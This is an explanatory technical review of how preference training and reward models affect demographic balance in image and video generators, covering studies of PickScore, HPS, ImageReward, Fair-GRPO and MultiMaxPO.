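Rafailov and colleagues motivate preference training with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should be able to identify the misconception, but it should not repeat it in half of its answers about the subject. The goal is to find the best answer in everything the model has learned and give that one nearly every time. This is the right goal for a factual question, and a reader can tell from a single answer whether it is correct.

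The prompt "a doctor" has no best picture in this sense. If a picture of a male doctor and a picture of a female doctor are equally well made, there is no reason to prefer either one, and neither picture shows how often the model generates male or female doctors.

A short proof shows that scoring pictures one at a time can't reward balance. Let a be the average score of a model's pictures of men, b the average score of its pictures of women, and m the share of men. The average score of everything the model draws is

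m·a + (1 − m)·b

This value changes linearly with m. If a and b differ, the average is highest when every picture shows the same gender. If they are equal, every mix scores the same, including 100 percent men. So no reward model can make the average peak at an even split. The penalty for drifting from the reference turns the line into a curve that can peak somewhere in between, but the position of that peak depends on the base model, as in the table above. Normalized entropy avoids this problem because it is computed from a whole set of pictures.

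### Language models lose variety too

Text and images differ less than the factual example suggests, because some text requests, such as one for a short story about a doctor, also have no single best answer. A language model that always made the doctor a man would have the same skew as an image generator that did so. But a story can leave out the doctor's gender and skin color, which a lifelike picture usually can't do.

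There is good evidence that tuned language models produce repetitive outputs, though most of it comes from reinforcement learning rather than DPO. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that without a KL penalty, a model's outputs keep getting less varied during training, and that the penalty preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites a similar loss in models trained on problems with checkable answers, which end up using fewer ways of solving them. An earlier theoretical paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, attributes the loss of variety to the standard goal of maximizing reward, which gives variety no value.

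Rafailov and colleagues expected the KL penalty to keep outputs varied. It helps, but how much depends on β and the reference model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that even the ideal tuned model can be narrow, so the collapse need not be a failure of training. The 60:40 example is consistent with this, since a gap of 2β left only 8 percent women in a model that had reached its target perfectly.

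Image models have this problem too. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that get high scores by settling on one style or by overexposing every picture. Wang and colleagues observe that DPO gradually reduces quality and diversity, and propose a version that limits changes likely to take a picture outside the range of natural images. Diversity of this kind may not help with representation, because a model could vary its lighting, camera angles and backgrounds widely and still draw every engineer as a man.

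Researchers sometimes even count concentration as an improvement. Li and colleagues illustrate their variant with a toy problem in which the preferred points form two clusters in a ratio of 6 to 4. Diffusion-DPO spreads its samples fairly widely, while their method concentrates on the larger cluster, and they describe this as more accurate alignment. That makes sense if the smaller cluster consists of slightly worse pictures, but if the larger cluster were men and the smaller one women, the method would drop the women. However, the team reports that its method makes real image models more diverse, so the toy problem may exaggerate the effect.

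### Pictures that are harmful by themselves

Preference training should carry over well to representational harm that is visible in a single picture, because a rater can reject a degrading caricature without knowing what else the model draws. In *DETONATE*, Prasad, Borah and colleagues (2025) tested image models on hateful prompts about race, gender and disability, and tuned Stable Diffusion XL with a variant of DPO. In the examples they show, the tuned model produces respectful pictures where other methods fail, including some where those methods missed nudity.

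Removing such pictures can still disturb the balance. Suppose half of the 60:40 model's pictures of women are degrading and score 2β lower than all its other pictures. Tuning cuts the degrading share of the women's pictures from 50 to about 12 percent, but it also raises the share of men from 60 to about 73 percent. This happens because the model makes fewer degrading pictures of women, and the score doesn't favor replacing them with better pictures of women over pictures of men. OpenAI's filters had the same side effect on the training data for DALL·E 2.

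A score can push a model towards balance if it changes with what the model already produces. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each output's reward by the probability of that outcome. If every picture would otherwise get a reward of 1 and men appear in 60 percent of them, a picture of a man gets 1/0.6, or 1.67, and a picture of a woman gets 1/0.4, or 2.5. The advantage for women shrinks as they become more common and disappears at an even split, wherever the model started. An image model doesn't output its probability of drawing a woman, so the developer has to estimate it by generating a batch of pictures and labeling them, which a group reward also requires.

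## Which people preference models favour, in images and video

A preference for one gender or race can shift a tuned model a long way even if it is too slight to notice in any single choice. Developers therefore need to know whether the scores they train on depend on the gender or race of the people shown. Two studies examined PickScore, HPS and ImageReward, three widely used public scores. One used the scores to improve individual images and tracked how the people in them changed. The other followed bias from the original human choices to tuned video models. Both found scores that depend on gender. The studies conflict on race, and some of the evidence for a preference for white people doesn't hold up.

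### Where the scores come from

All three are reward models trained on people's choices between images generated from the same prompt. They differ in who made the choices and what instructions the people choosing had.

| | PickScore | HPS (version 2) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | 4,375 users of a web app | 57 paid annotators | Trained annotators from a data company |
| Prompts | 37,523, written by the same users | About 108,000, from user prompts edited by ChatGPT and photo captions | 8,878, from a public collection of user prompts |
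| Comparisons | 583,747 | 798,090 | 136,892 |
| Instructions | Pick the picture you prefer, or a tie | Weigh fit to the prompt against quality, with quality usually first | Weigh fit, fidelity and harmlessness |
| Starting network | CLIP | CLIP | BLIP |

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) found users for *Pick-a-Pic* through social media. The app showed each user two pictures generated from the user's own prompt, asked for a choice between them, then replaced the rejected one and asked again. The team blocked a list of sexual phrases and banned people who generated sexual content, but acknowledged that some remained in the data.

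Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, write that they collected prompts and images to eliminate bias. They corrected for bias in the styles that prompts request and in the choice of image models. Many user prompts ask for the style of a particular website or illustrator (about 15 percent of those in one collection name Greg Rutkowski), and earlier datasets drew mostly on one family of image models. The team's procedure does not balance the people in the pictures. The team also warns that the 57 annotators may have biases of their own.

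Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the annotators for *ImageReward* the most explicit rules about harm. Annotators had to treat pornographic, violent or prejudiced pictures as harmful and rank the more toxic of two pictures lower, even if it fit the prompt better. They could also flag a picture for violating protected groups. They flagged none, but checking pictures one at a time can't detect demographic skew.

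The scores reflect both the annotators' choices and CLIP's earlier training. PickScore and HPS are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, which had already learned from captioned pictures what a "nurse" tends to look like. If HPS gives a picture of a female nurse a higher score than one of a male nurse, the annotators may have preferred pictures of women, or CLIP may have matched women more closely to the word before fine-tuning. Both studies therefore also tested plain CLIP.

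The preference models clearly did pick up some of the choosers' taste. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) tested five of them, including all three discussed here, on pictures of faces with the caption "a photo of a face", and reports a bias toward attractive faces that persists with other captions. CLIP and LAION-Aesthetics, a model that scores beauty without seeing the prompt, did not show the same pattern. LAION-Aesthetics is an odd control, though, because it was also trained on people's ratings of pictures, as Wu and colleagues mention. A preference for attractive faces could easily become a preference for a race or gender if the choosers' idea of attractiveness favors some groups.

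### Raising the score of a single picture

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, left the image models unchanged and adjusted only the random noise from which each picture starts. They used three models that turn noise into a picture in one step: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. A method called ReNO works out how a small change to the noise would raise the reward, makes that change and draws the picture again. It repeats this 100 times, with each update taking the form

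ε ← ε + η ∇[ K(ε) + λ R(G(ε, p), p) ]

Here ε is the noise, p the prompt, G the frozen image model and R the reward model. K keeps the noise from becoming too unusual, λ is the weight of the reward, η is the step size, and ∇ gives the direction in which the bracketed total rises fastest. If R measured only quality, the updates would make the picture sharper or match the prompt better, with no reason to change the person in it.

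The test for sexualization used prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", combining two genders and six races with 35 ordinary objects and settings, including a pizza, a smartphone, a couch and a beach. A classifier sorted each picture into one of four levels of sexual content. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of pictures above the lowest level by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The largest overall rise in this share was 25 points, with PickScore and PixArt-α. Exposed skin, as a fraction of the visible person, also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

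None of these prompts asked for anything sexual. The most likely source is PickScore's training data, since the app's users chose pictures for their own enjoyment and the filters let some sexual ones through. Wu's team had screened out sexual prompts before generating pictures, and ImageReward's annotators had instructions to rank sexual pictures lower. But instructions can't be the whole explanation, because ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic score also raised the rate more for women than for men with SD-Turbo, and the aesthetic score doesn't take the prompt into account.

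Sexualization is visible in a single picture, so preference training could have reduced it. With PickScore's data, the reward pushed the other way.

### From non-white to white

The second test needed pictures of, say, a Black female doctor generated from a neutral prompt such as "photo of a doctor". Image models rarely produce these by chance, so the researchers searched for noise that would. They used FLUX.1-dev to generate three reference pictures for each combination of four races, two genders and 15 occupations, then adjusted the noise until the neutral prompt gave a picture close to the reference, as measured by CLIP. The search sometimes failed, so the groups started out unequal in size. They then used ReNO to raise the reward with the same neutral prompt.

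| Reward | Non-white people who looked white afterwards |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

With HPS and ImageReward, more than 80 percent of the pictures of Black people changed to show white people. People who already looked white nearly always stayed that way. With ImageReward, more than 39 percent of the pictures of women changed to show men, as did more than 26 percent with CLIP.

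The reward must account for at least part of the change, because the result depended on whether the noise was adjusted to raise or lower the score. When Abdel Magid's team adjusted it to lower the score, non-white people mostly kept their race, and with HPS and ImageReward more of the others came to look Black. The search had pushed the noise into an unusual region where "doctor" gives a Black woman, so any large change might return the picture to the image model's default, often a white man, whatever the reward was. However, a simple return to the default wouldn't depend on the direction of the adjustment.

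The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. To label race and gender, the team averaged the CLIP embeddings of photographs of real people who had stated their own race and gender, then assigned each generated picture to the nearest average. The same model also helped to find the starting noise and served as one of the rewards, and HPS is derived from CLIP too. If optimization brightened the light or smoothed the skin in a way that CLIP associates with white faces, the label could change more than a viewer's impression would. The researchers tried measuring skin tone instead, but lighting and shading distorted it. Labeling error can't account for the whole effect, though, because the change is obvious in some of the pictures they show.

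The three percentages also don't show which reward is more biased, because a reward with a larger effective weight can move a picture further even if it is no more biased. ReNO's default weights range from 0.01 for CLIP to 5.0 for HPS because the scores have different scales.

The results also don't show what a fine-tuned image model would draw. Noise optimization pushes one picture toward its highest score, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's behavior on many prompts at once, usually with a penalty for drifting from the original. The 89.2 percent figure is better read as a sign of the direction in which HPS pushes images than as a forecast of a tuned model's output.

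### Scores for matched pictures

The study's second part used three existing collections of synthetic images, without altering them. Each collection is made up of sets of images that differ mainly in the person's race or gender. CausalFace contains plain faces, while the other two show people in jobs and everyday scenes. The reward models scored every image in a set against the same prompt, such as "a photo of a dishonest person" or "a photo of a nurse". The team then estimated how much the scores depended on race, gender and the combination of the two.

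HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest on average and Asian people lowest, for both positive and negative words. This looks more like a general preference for pictures of white people than a stereotype. A stereotype that white people are honest, for example, would raise their scores for "honest" and lower them for "dishonest". VQAScore, which uses another AI model to judge whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, did follow a stereotypical pattern, ranking white people highest for positive words and much lower for negative ones.

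The ranking fits the drift toward white faces, but not the reported effect of lowering the score. If Asian people get the lowest scores, lowering the score should have produced more Asian faces, but the increase was in Black faces. How easily changing the noise turns one face into another may matter as much as the scores.

Gender gaps were largest for occupations. In CausalFace, an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the widest gaps named a job. Women's faces tended to score higher for jobs that employ mostly women, according to US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, and men's faces for jobs that employ mostly men. Men's faces also scored higher for a substantial number of majority-female jobs, but women's faces did not score higher for majority-male ones.

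A reward that gives a bonus to the usual gender for a job would push even an accurate generator past that gender's real share of the job. A link between the reward and employment shares therefore doesn't ensure accuracy.

The pictures are imperfectly matched, since some sets also differ in earrings, facial hair or small background details, and the generator that made them may draw some groups better than others. The racial order was the same across three collections, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one, but a flaw common to image generators could still produce it. Gender gaps were smaller in pictures with uniforms and workplaces than in pictures of faces alone. When a picture contains other evidence that someone is a nurse, the score seems to depend less on the person's gender.

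### From choices to tuned video models

Video developers often tune their models with reward models made for still images, applied to individual frames. To test the effects of this tuning, Zefan Cai, Haoyi Qiu and colleagues compared two public video models with existing tuned versions in *From Preferences to Prejudice*. They compared ModelScope with InstructVideo, and VideoCrafter-2 with T2V-Turbo.

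The researchers wrote 42 prompts about everyday activities, such as "A person is baking a batch of cookies", and made ten videos for each, or 420 per model. Another 294 prompts each named one of seven ethnic groups ("An East Asian person is baking..."). Three AI models labeled 16 frames from every video and voted on the person's gender and ethnicity. In a check of 400 videos, their vote matched the majority of three human annotators 99 percent of the time for gender and 83 percent for ethnicity.

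The study has three measures:

- **Gender skew** is the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total. It runs from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), so a value of 0.5 means three men for every woman.
- **Overrepresentation** of an ethnic group is its share of the videos minus the share it would have if all groups were equal.
- **Diversity** is the chance that two randomly chosen videos show people from different groups. With shares p₁ to p₇, this is 1 − (p₁² + … + p₇²). It is 0 if everyone is white and about 0.86 if all seven groups are equal.

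The team measured gender skew on the prompts that name an ethnicity, because the other prompts produced almost only white people.

| Model | Gender skew | Men (%) | White overrepresentation, as reported | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 0.481 | 74 | 0.769 | 0.054 |
| InstructVideo (tuned) | 0.529 | 76 | 0.783 | 0.027 |
| VideoCrafter-2 | 0.758 | 88 | 0.691 | 0.125 |
| T2V-Turbo (tuned) | 0.831 | 92 | 0.638 | 0.112 |

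Male skew rose by 0.048 in the first pair and 0.073 in the second, or about two and four more men per hundred people. Diversity fell in both pairs. Only the 0.073 rise was statistically significant. Most of the skew predated the tuning, and it didn't come from the large collection of training videos the team examined, which showed slightly more women than men doing these activities.

In the second pair, white overrepresentation appears to fall even though diversity falls too. Cai and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between reducing bias and keeping variety. A simpler explanation is that the baseline for the scores changed. With seven groups, an equal share is 14.3 percent, so no group can score below −0.143. But the study reports −0.195 for Black people in ModelScope's videos, which would require a negative share.

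The reported scores make sense if the equal share was calculated only over the groups that appeared at least once. That share would be 20 percent for VideoCrafter-2, which showed five groups, and 25 percent for T2V-Turbo, which showed four. Adding it back makes every score correspond to a whole number of videos, up to rounding, and the totals come to 420.

| Group | VideoCrafter-2 | T2V-Turbo (tuned) |
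|---|---|---|
| White | 374 | 373 |
| Middle Eastern | 19 | 43 |
| East Asian | 21 | 3 |
| Black | 4 | 0 |
| Latino | 2 | 1 |

The number of white people hardly changed. Their measured overrepresentation fell because Black people disappeared from the videos, which raised the equal share used for comparison. By the same calculation, white people appeared in 407 of ModelScope's videos and 413 of InstructVideo's. So neither pair shows that tuning made white people noticeably less dominant.

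### The missing base rate

Cai's team also looked for the source of the bias in the human choices used to train HPS and PickScore. For gender, it sensibly kept only the pairs in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman. People chose the man more often for 18 of 26 activities in the HPS data, and the woman more often for 11 of 18 in the PickScore data. The PickScore result is weak, since tossing a coin for each activity would give a split at least that uneven about 48 percent of the time. For the HPS data, the figure is 8 percent.

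For ethnicity, the study reports "a strong preference for the White group" because white people make up 43.34 percent of those chosen in the HPS data and 40.08 percent in PickScore's. These shares are not adjusted for how often each group appears in the pictures annotators chose from. If 43 percent of the people pictured were white, annotators who ignored ethnicity would choose a white person about 43 percent of the time. But if 60 percent were white, the same figure would mean that annotators avoided them. The method used for gender would have worked here too, by counting how often the picture with a white person wins when only one of the two shows one.

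A later part of the same study is a fairer test. The image model FLUX generated 100 pictures for every combination of ethnicity and activity, so each group was equally common, and the reward models scored them against prompts that didn't mention ethnicity. The team converted the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent, so neutral scores would give each group 14.3 percent. White people got 15.0 percent from PickScore, 12.4 from HPS version 2.1 and 10.1 from version 2.0, which was the lowest share version 2.0 gave any group. Plain CLIP gave them 16.1 percent, more than any of the models trained on people's choices.

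This contradicts the ranking that Abdel Magid and colleagues found, in which HPS scored white people highest. Both teams used sets of pictures that varied race and kept the rest similar, but one team mostly paired race with adjectives and jobs, and the other with activities such as baking and fishing. They also used different image generators. At the least, HPS doesn't favour white people in every test. Neither study shows that such a preference comes from the human choices HPS was trained on.

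### Three scores, one video model

Comparing public models leaves many differences uncontrolled, so Cai's team tuned a faster version of VideoCrafter-2 itself. The team trained it for 200 steps to raise the score of its frames, using one reward model at a time. This is a closer test of preference training than adjusting noise, because it changes the model's parameters.

| Reward model | Gap in its scores (men minus women) | Gender skew of the videos | Men (%) | White people, of 420 videos |
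|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.803 | 90 | 374 |
| HPS 2.0 | +0.60 | 0.912 | 96 | 364 |
| HPS 2.1 | −0.10 | 0.227 | 61 | 390 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 0.371 | 69 | 371 |

The gap is the difference between average scores for pictures of men and women, in standard deviations. The last column again converts the reported scores into videos. The direction of every gender shift matches the sign of the gap. Whether preference tuning amplifies bias depends on the reward model, and two of the three made the videos more balanced by gender.

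The sizes of the gaps and the shifts match less well. A gap of 0.60 moved the odds of seeing a man from about 9 to 1 up to 22 to 1. A gap of 0.10 in the other direction moved them from 9 to 1 down to less than 2 to 1, a proportionally larger shift. This may be because the scores for FLUX's still pictures differ from those for the frames the video model produces. A developer who measured a gap of 0.10 and judged it harmless would have been wrong.

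HPS 2.1 also shows why the public models are hard to interpret. T2V-Turbo, which was trained with HPS 2.1 and two other reward models, depicted men more often than its predecessor did. Training a closely related model with HPS 2.1 alone made it depict men much less often. Something else in T2V-Turbo's training must have increased the share of men.

The improvement in gender balance didn't extend to ethnicity. After tuning with HPS 2.1, white people appeared in 390 of the 420 videos, up from 374, and nearly everyone else looked Middle Eastern. The study describes this as better balance for white and Black people, again because the equal share shifts.

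Tuning also made people's appearance steadier within each video. The share of videos with the same gender label in all 16 frames rose from 88.5 percent before tuning to 98.3 percent with HPS 2.0. Cai and colleagues worry that smoother videos make stereotypes more convincing. They may be right, but it is a defect when a person's apparent gender changes from frame to frame, and fixing it doesn't change who appears.

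### Preferences constructed on purpose

The last experiment is the most informative in either study because the researchers controlled the preferences themselves. They paired FLUX's pictures of men with its pictures of women of the same ethnicity doing the same activity. With 100 pictures of each gender for every combination of 42 activities and seven ethnic groups, this gave 2.94 million pairs. They made two datasets from these pairs, labelling the man's picture as preferred throughout one and the woman's throughout the other. They added 537,660 pairs of pictures without faces from the HPS data to both, then trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from CLIP.

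The man-preferring reward model had a gap of +1.53 and the woman-preferring one had a gap of −0.74. Tuning the video model with the man-preferring reward model raised its gender skew from 0.80 to 0.96, or from 90 to 98 percent men. Tuning it with the woman-preferring one instead lowered the skew to 0.31, or 65 percent men. Since only the labels differed, the choices in the data must have caused the difference between the two video models. Neither the comparisons of public models nor the noise experiment can establish this.

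The same technique can therefore reduce a bias, at least in gender and on average, but it is still far from a method for fair representation. Every picture of a woman ranked above every picture of a man, so nothing in the reward would have stopped the shift at an even split. The model ended at 65 percent men because of where it began, how strong the reward was and when training stopped. The off-the-shelf HPS 2.1 came closer to balance, although it wasn't designed to.

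The effect also varied by ethnicity and activity. The woman-preferring reward reduced the share of men to 55 percent in videos of East Asian people, but only to 70 percent in videos of Black people. Sleeping, stretching and reading were among the most sensitive activities. The team reported only gender for these two models, so it is unclear how the tuning affected ethnic diversity or video quality.

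Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral reward model, arguing that it would reinforce the video model's existing imbalance. The formula linking score gaps to shares implies that a neutral reward would instead leave the imbalance roughly unchanged, so there is still good reason not to expect it to correct the imbalance. They suggest mixing preference pairs that favour men with pairs that favour women until the output is balanced, but they didn't test this. The right mixture would depend on the video model, whereas a reward for balance itself could use the same target every time.

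They also warn that others could use the method to exclude a group on purpose. Their own man-preferring model nearly excludes women, with 98 percent men after 200 training steps.

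## Rewarding a balanced set of images: Fair-GRPO and MultiMaxPO

A fixed score for each image can't produce balance, because the right correction depends on what else the model draws. Since 2023, several teams have instead trained image models on whole batches. The model generates a batch of images for one prompt, a classifier labels the people in them, and training makes the under-represented groups more likely. These methods widen the range of people the models draw. The gains look large in images pooled from many prompts, but much smaller in the images for a single prompt.

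### Giving each face a target

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 toward a demographic mix that the developer chooses. In each round, the model generates 24 images from a prompt for a photo of the face of someone in a particular occupation, and a classifier estimates how likely each face is to be male or female. The program then finds the smallest change in those estimates that would make the batch match the target. If 18 of the 24 faces look male and the target is an even split, it relabels as female the six or so faces that the classifier was least sure were male.

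Even a perfectly fair model would rarely draw exactly 12 men and 12 women. The program therefore averages over many random batches drawn from the target mix, and ignores any face whose label varies too much between them. In outline, training then minimizes

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ₁ L_img + λ₂ L_face

Here N is the number of images, xᵢ is one of them, yᵢ is its assigned label, and p is the classifier's probability for that label. L_img measures how much each image differs from the one the original model makes from the same starting noise. L_face measures how much the face differs from the most similar real one in a collection of photographs, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The first term turns some of the men into women, while L_img preserves the rest of the picture and L_face keeps the face realistic.

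Shen's team tested the model on 50 occupations not used in training and measured the average gap between groups' shares. Training for gender and race together cut the gender gap from 0.67 to 0.16, or from a split of about 84:16 to 58:42. The gap between four racial groups fell from 0.42 to 0.09. When the team trained for race alone, the gender gap grew to 0.74, so balancing one trait can make another less balanced.

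The target doesn't have to be even. In one experiment, the team aimed for 25 percent of the people shown in every occupation to be over about 40, while still balancing gender and race. The tuned model's images averaged 24.8 percent. Without an age target, training for gender and race had cut the share of older people from 20 to 15 percent.

This method requires a classifier that lets the program calculate how each change to the image affects the label, whereas reinforcement learning requires only a score, which can be as simple as a count.

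### Comparing answers to the same prompt

The reinforcement-learning method that image researchers adopted comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on teaching a language model to solve math problems. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected reward, so that training can tell whether an answer did better than expected. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that second network is usually about as large as the model itself. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops it. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training compares each one's reward, Rᵢ, with the group's average:

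Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

The result, Aᵢ, is the answer's advantage, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose a model writes four answers and only one is correct. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the steps that led to the correct answer more likely and those that led to the wrong answers less likely. It also limits the size of each update and usually adds a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more answers per prompt than other methods, because it learns only from comparing them.

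Ordinary GRPO scores each output separately, then compares the scores within the group. Sixteen equally good pictures of male doctors would therefore all have an advantage of 0.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to flow matching models, close relatives of diffusion models that include Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. These models normally turn the same starting noise into the same picture every time, but reinforcement learning needs a model that can produce varied results and calculate how likely each one was. The team therefore added random noise at every step and adjusted the step so that the overall distribution of finished images stayed the same. They trained on rough images made in 10 steps instead of 40, which made training more than four times as fast. The tuned model still uses all 40 steps when it makes images for users.

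Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval, which tests whether a model draws the requested objects, from 63 to 95 percent. With the KL penalty, one measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 4.01. Without it, the model also reached 95 percent, but the quality measure fell to 2.77. When Liu and colleagues used PickScore as the reward, removing the penalty didn't harm quality, but the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results.

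### Fair-GRPO rewards whoever is rare

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, made the reward itself depend on the group. Their method, Fair-GRPO, generates 20 images for a prompt, and classifiers label the gender, age group and race of the person in each. If N_k of the N images fall in category k, each image in that category earns

r = log((N − N_k) / N_k)

In a smaller group of 12 men and 4 women, each picture of a man earns log(4/12), or about −1.1, and each picture of a woman earns log(12/4), or about +1.1. Training therefore makes women more common. At eight of each, every picture earns 0. If training overshoots to 4 men and 12 women, the rewards switch signs and training makes men more common. The same rule can therefore raise the share of women in pictures of engineers and the share of men in pictures of nurses, without the developer having to measure either skew beforehand.

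With more than two categories, an even split no longer gives a reward of 0. Twenty images spread evenly over five races would each get a reward of log(16/4), or 1.39, so Fair-GRPO subtracts the average over the categories. It then limits each reward to between −5 and 5, adds up the rewards for gender, age and race, and trains the model much as Flow-GRPO does, with a KL penalty. Chen's team acknowledges that because Fair-GRPO balances the three traits separately, a set in which all the women are young and all the men are old could still score well. Shen's team had avoided this by setting its age target within each combination of gender and race.

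Chen's team combines its results in a score from 0 to 1 called MGBI, which is based on normalized entropy. Half of the score comes from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person", and half from the model's near-worst results on nine prompts that add a descriptor, such as "successful" or "aggressive". Fair-GRPO raised the score from 0.52 to 0.68 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.66 to 0.79 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. On neutral prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's gender entropy was already 0.99, so the improvement there came from age (0.50 to 0.62) and race (0.81 to 0.89).

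The results for individual descriptors are more mixed. The table gives the entropy before and after training for three of them.

| Descriptor | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 0.55 → 0.87 |
| Intelligent | 0.17 → 0.44 | 0.60 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.91 |
| Successful | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.41 | 0.70 → 0.77 |

Gender balance got worse for three of the nine descriptors, and age balance got worse for five. For "professional", the share of the rarer gender fell from about 27 to 21 percent, yet Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with pictures for this descriptor and describe the result as near-uniform in gender. Gender balance improved most for "aggressive", where the rarer gender went from about 0.5 to 9 percent of the pictures. The team trained on 10,000 neutral prompts, and the balance learned from them doesn't seem to carry over reliably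 to a prompt about a successful person.

Image quality barely changed. The score for how well images matched the prompt rose from 0.229 to 0.232, PickScore stayed at 0.212, and an aesthetic score fell from 5.79 to 5.76. For comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on the team's own collection of portraits raised MGBI to 0.62 but cut the aesthetic score to 5.34.

Chen's team also reports that realism improved, citing a drop in Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 143 to 135. FID measures how much a set of generated images, taken as a whole, differs from a set of real photographs, so lower is better. But the real photographs came mostly from face collections that the team had chosen for their demographic balance. Generating a wider range of people would therefore lower the FID even if no single picture looked more real.

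### MultiMaxPO rewards the best example of each category

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, ask a different question of a batch: does it contain at least one clear example of every category? Their method, MultiMaxPO, gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for every category. For a set of k images, it takes the highest score in each category and adds these up:

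G = Σ_d max_i r_d(xᵢ)

where r_d(xᵢ) is image i's score for category d. This is the "max@k" objective, applied to each category separately. Suppose there are five categories and five images, and each image scores 0.8 for one category and 0.05 for the other four. If all five images show the same category, G is 0.8 + 4 × 0.05, or 1.0. If each shows a different one, G is 5 × 0.8, or 4.0. The order of the two operations matters. Adding up each image's scores first would give every image 1.0 and reveal nothing about the set.

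If every image belongs clearly to one category, and the model draws category d with probability q_d, the expected value of G is

Σ_d [1 − (1 − q_d)^k]

Each term is the chance that the category appears at least once among k images. With k = 1, the sum is always 1, whatever the mix. With any larger k, the sum is highest when all categories are equally likely. The gain from making a category slightly more common is proportional to k(1 − q_d)^(k−1), which is larger for rarer categories. With k = 5, a small increase adds about 35 times as much to the sum for a category at 3 percent as for one at 60 percent.

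During training, the model draws 16 images per prompt. An image earns credit in a category to the extent that it beats the best image in a comparison group, averaged over all possible groups of the right size. The method puts the credits for each category on a common scale, adds them up and uses the total in place of GRPO's advantage.

The team first tested this on a task where classifier errors could not affect the scores. It trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to cover seven color categories that a program computes directly from the pixels. The average of the best scores in a batch rose from 0.236 to 0.370, while ordinary GRPO, which scores each image separately, lowered it to 0.227.

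For people, the team trained on 1,080 neutral prompts ("a photo of the face of a person", with various settings and expressions). CLIP provided the scores for five perceived races: white, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino. The test used 200 occupations with 16 images each. The Fairness Score compares each category's share of all these images, p_d, with an equal share:

F = 1 − Σ_d |p_d − 1/D| / (2(1 − 1/D))

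D is the number of categories. F is 1 when all categories have equal shares and 0 when everyone is in one category. CLIP labeled the test images, as did two models that were not used in training: the language model Qwen2.5-VL and the face classifier FairFace.

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP | Qwen2.5-VL | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 |
| GRPO, each image scored separately | 0.450 | 0.285 | 0.521 |
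| GRPO, count-based reward | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 |

MultiMaxPO beat the count-based method, which the team modeled on Fair-GRPO, by 0.18, 0.26 and 0.21. In one run, FairFace labeled 57 percent of the people pictured as white before training and 27 percent after. The Indian share rose from 6 to 14 percent, the Asian share from 10 to 19 percent, and the Black share only from 3 to 8 percent. Image quality and fit to the prompt stayed the same or improved slightly.

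Onoda and colleagues suggest two reasons why counting falls short. First, it assigns each image only to its most likely category. If the classifier considers a face 40 percent likely to be Latino and 30 percent likely to be Indian, the face doesn't count at all toward "Indian". Second, if no image in the batch counts as Indian, no image is rewarded for that category. MultiMaxPO would still reward the face with the 30 percent score, because that is the highest score for "Indian" in the batch.

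The first reason can't explain much on its own, because the team tried two versions of the reward that use the full probabilities and neither did better than plain counting. A more important difference may be that MultiMaxPO scales each category's credits separately, so a slight lead in a category where every image scores low still counts. The published experiments don't isolate the effect of this separate scaling.

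The comparison may also be slightly unfair to counting. An empty category would cause a division by zero, so the team's version adds a constant of 0.000001. Each empty category then gets a reward of about 16.6, which raises the average that the method subtracts from the other rewards. Suppose a batch of 16 shows 11 white people, 4 Latino people, 1 Indian person and nobody Black or Asian. After the subtraction and the limit at −5, white and Latino people both earn −5 and the Indian person earns −4.5, so the reward no longer distinguishes a group of 11 from a group of 4. One of the full-probability versions avoids this problem because its counts never reach zero, but it did no better. The constant therefore probably explains only a small part of the gap.

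### Balanced totals, unbalanced batches

The Fairness Score pools images from all 200 occupations, so it can hide imbalances within each one, as pooled entropy can. To look at single prompts, the team also used FairFace's labels to measure the share of 16-image batches that contained all five races. It was 9 percent before training, 17 percent with the count-based method and 19 percent with MultiMaxPO. A model that drew each race with equal probability for every prompt would reach 86 percent.

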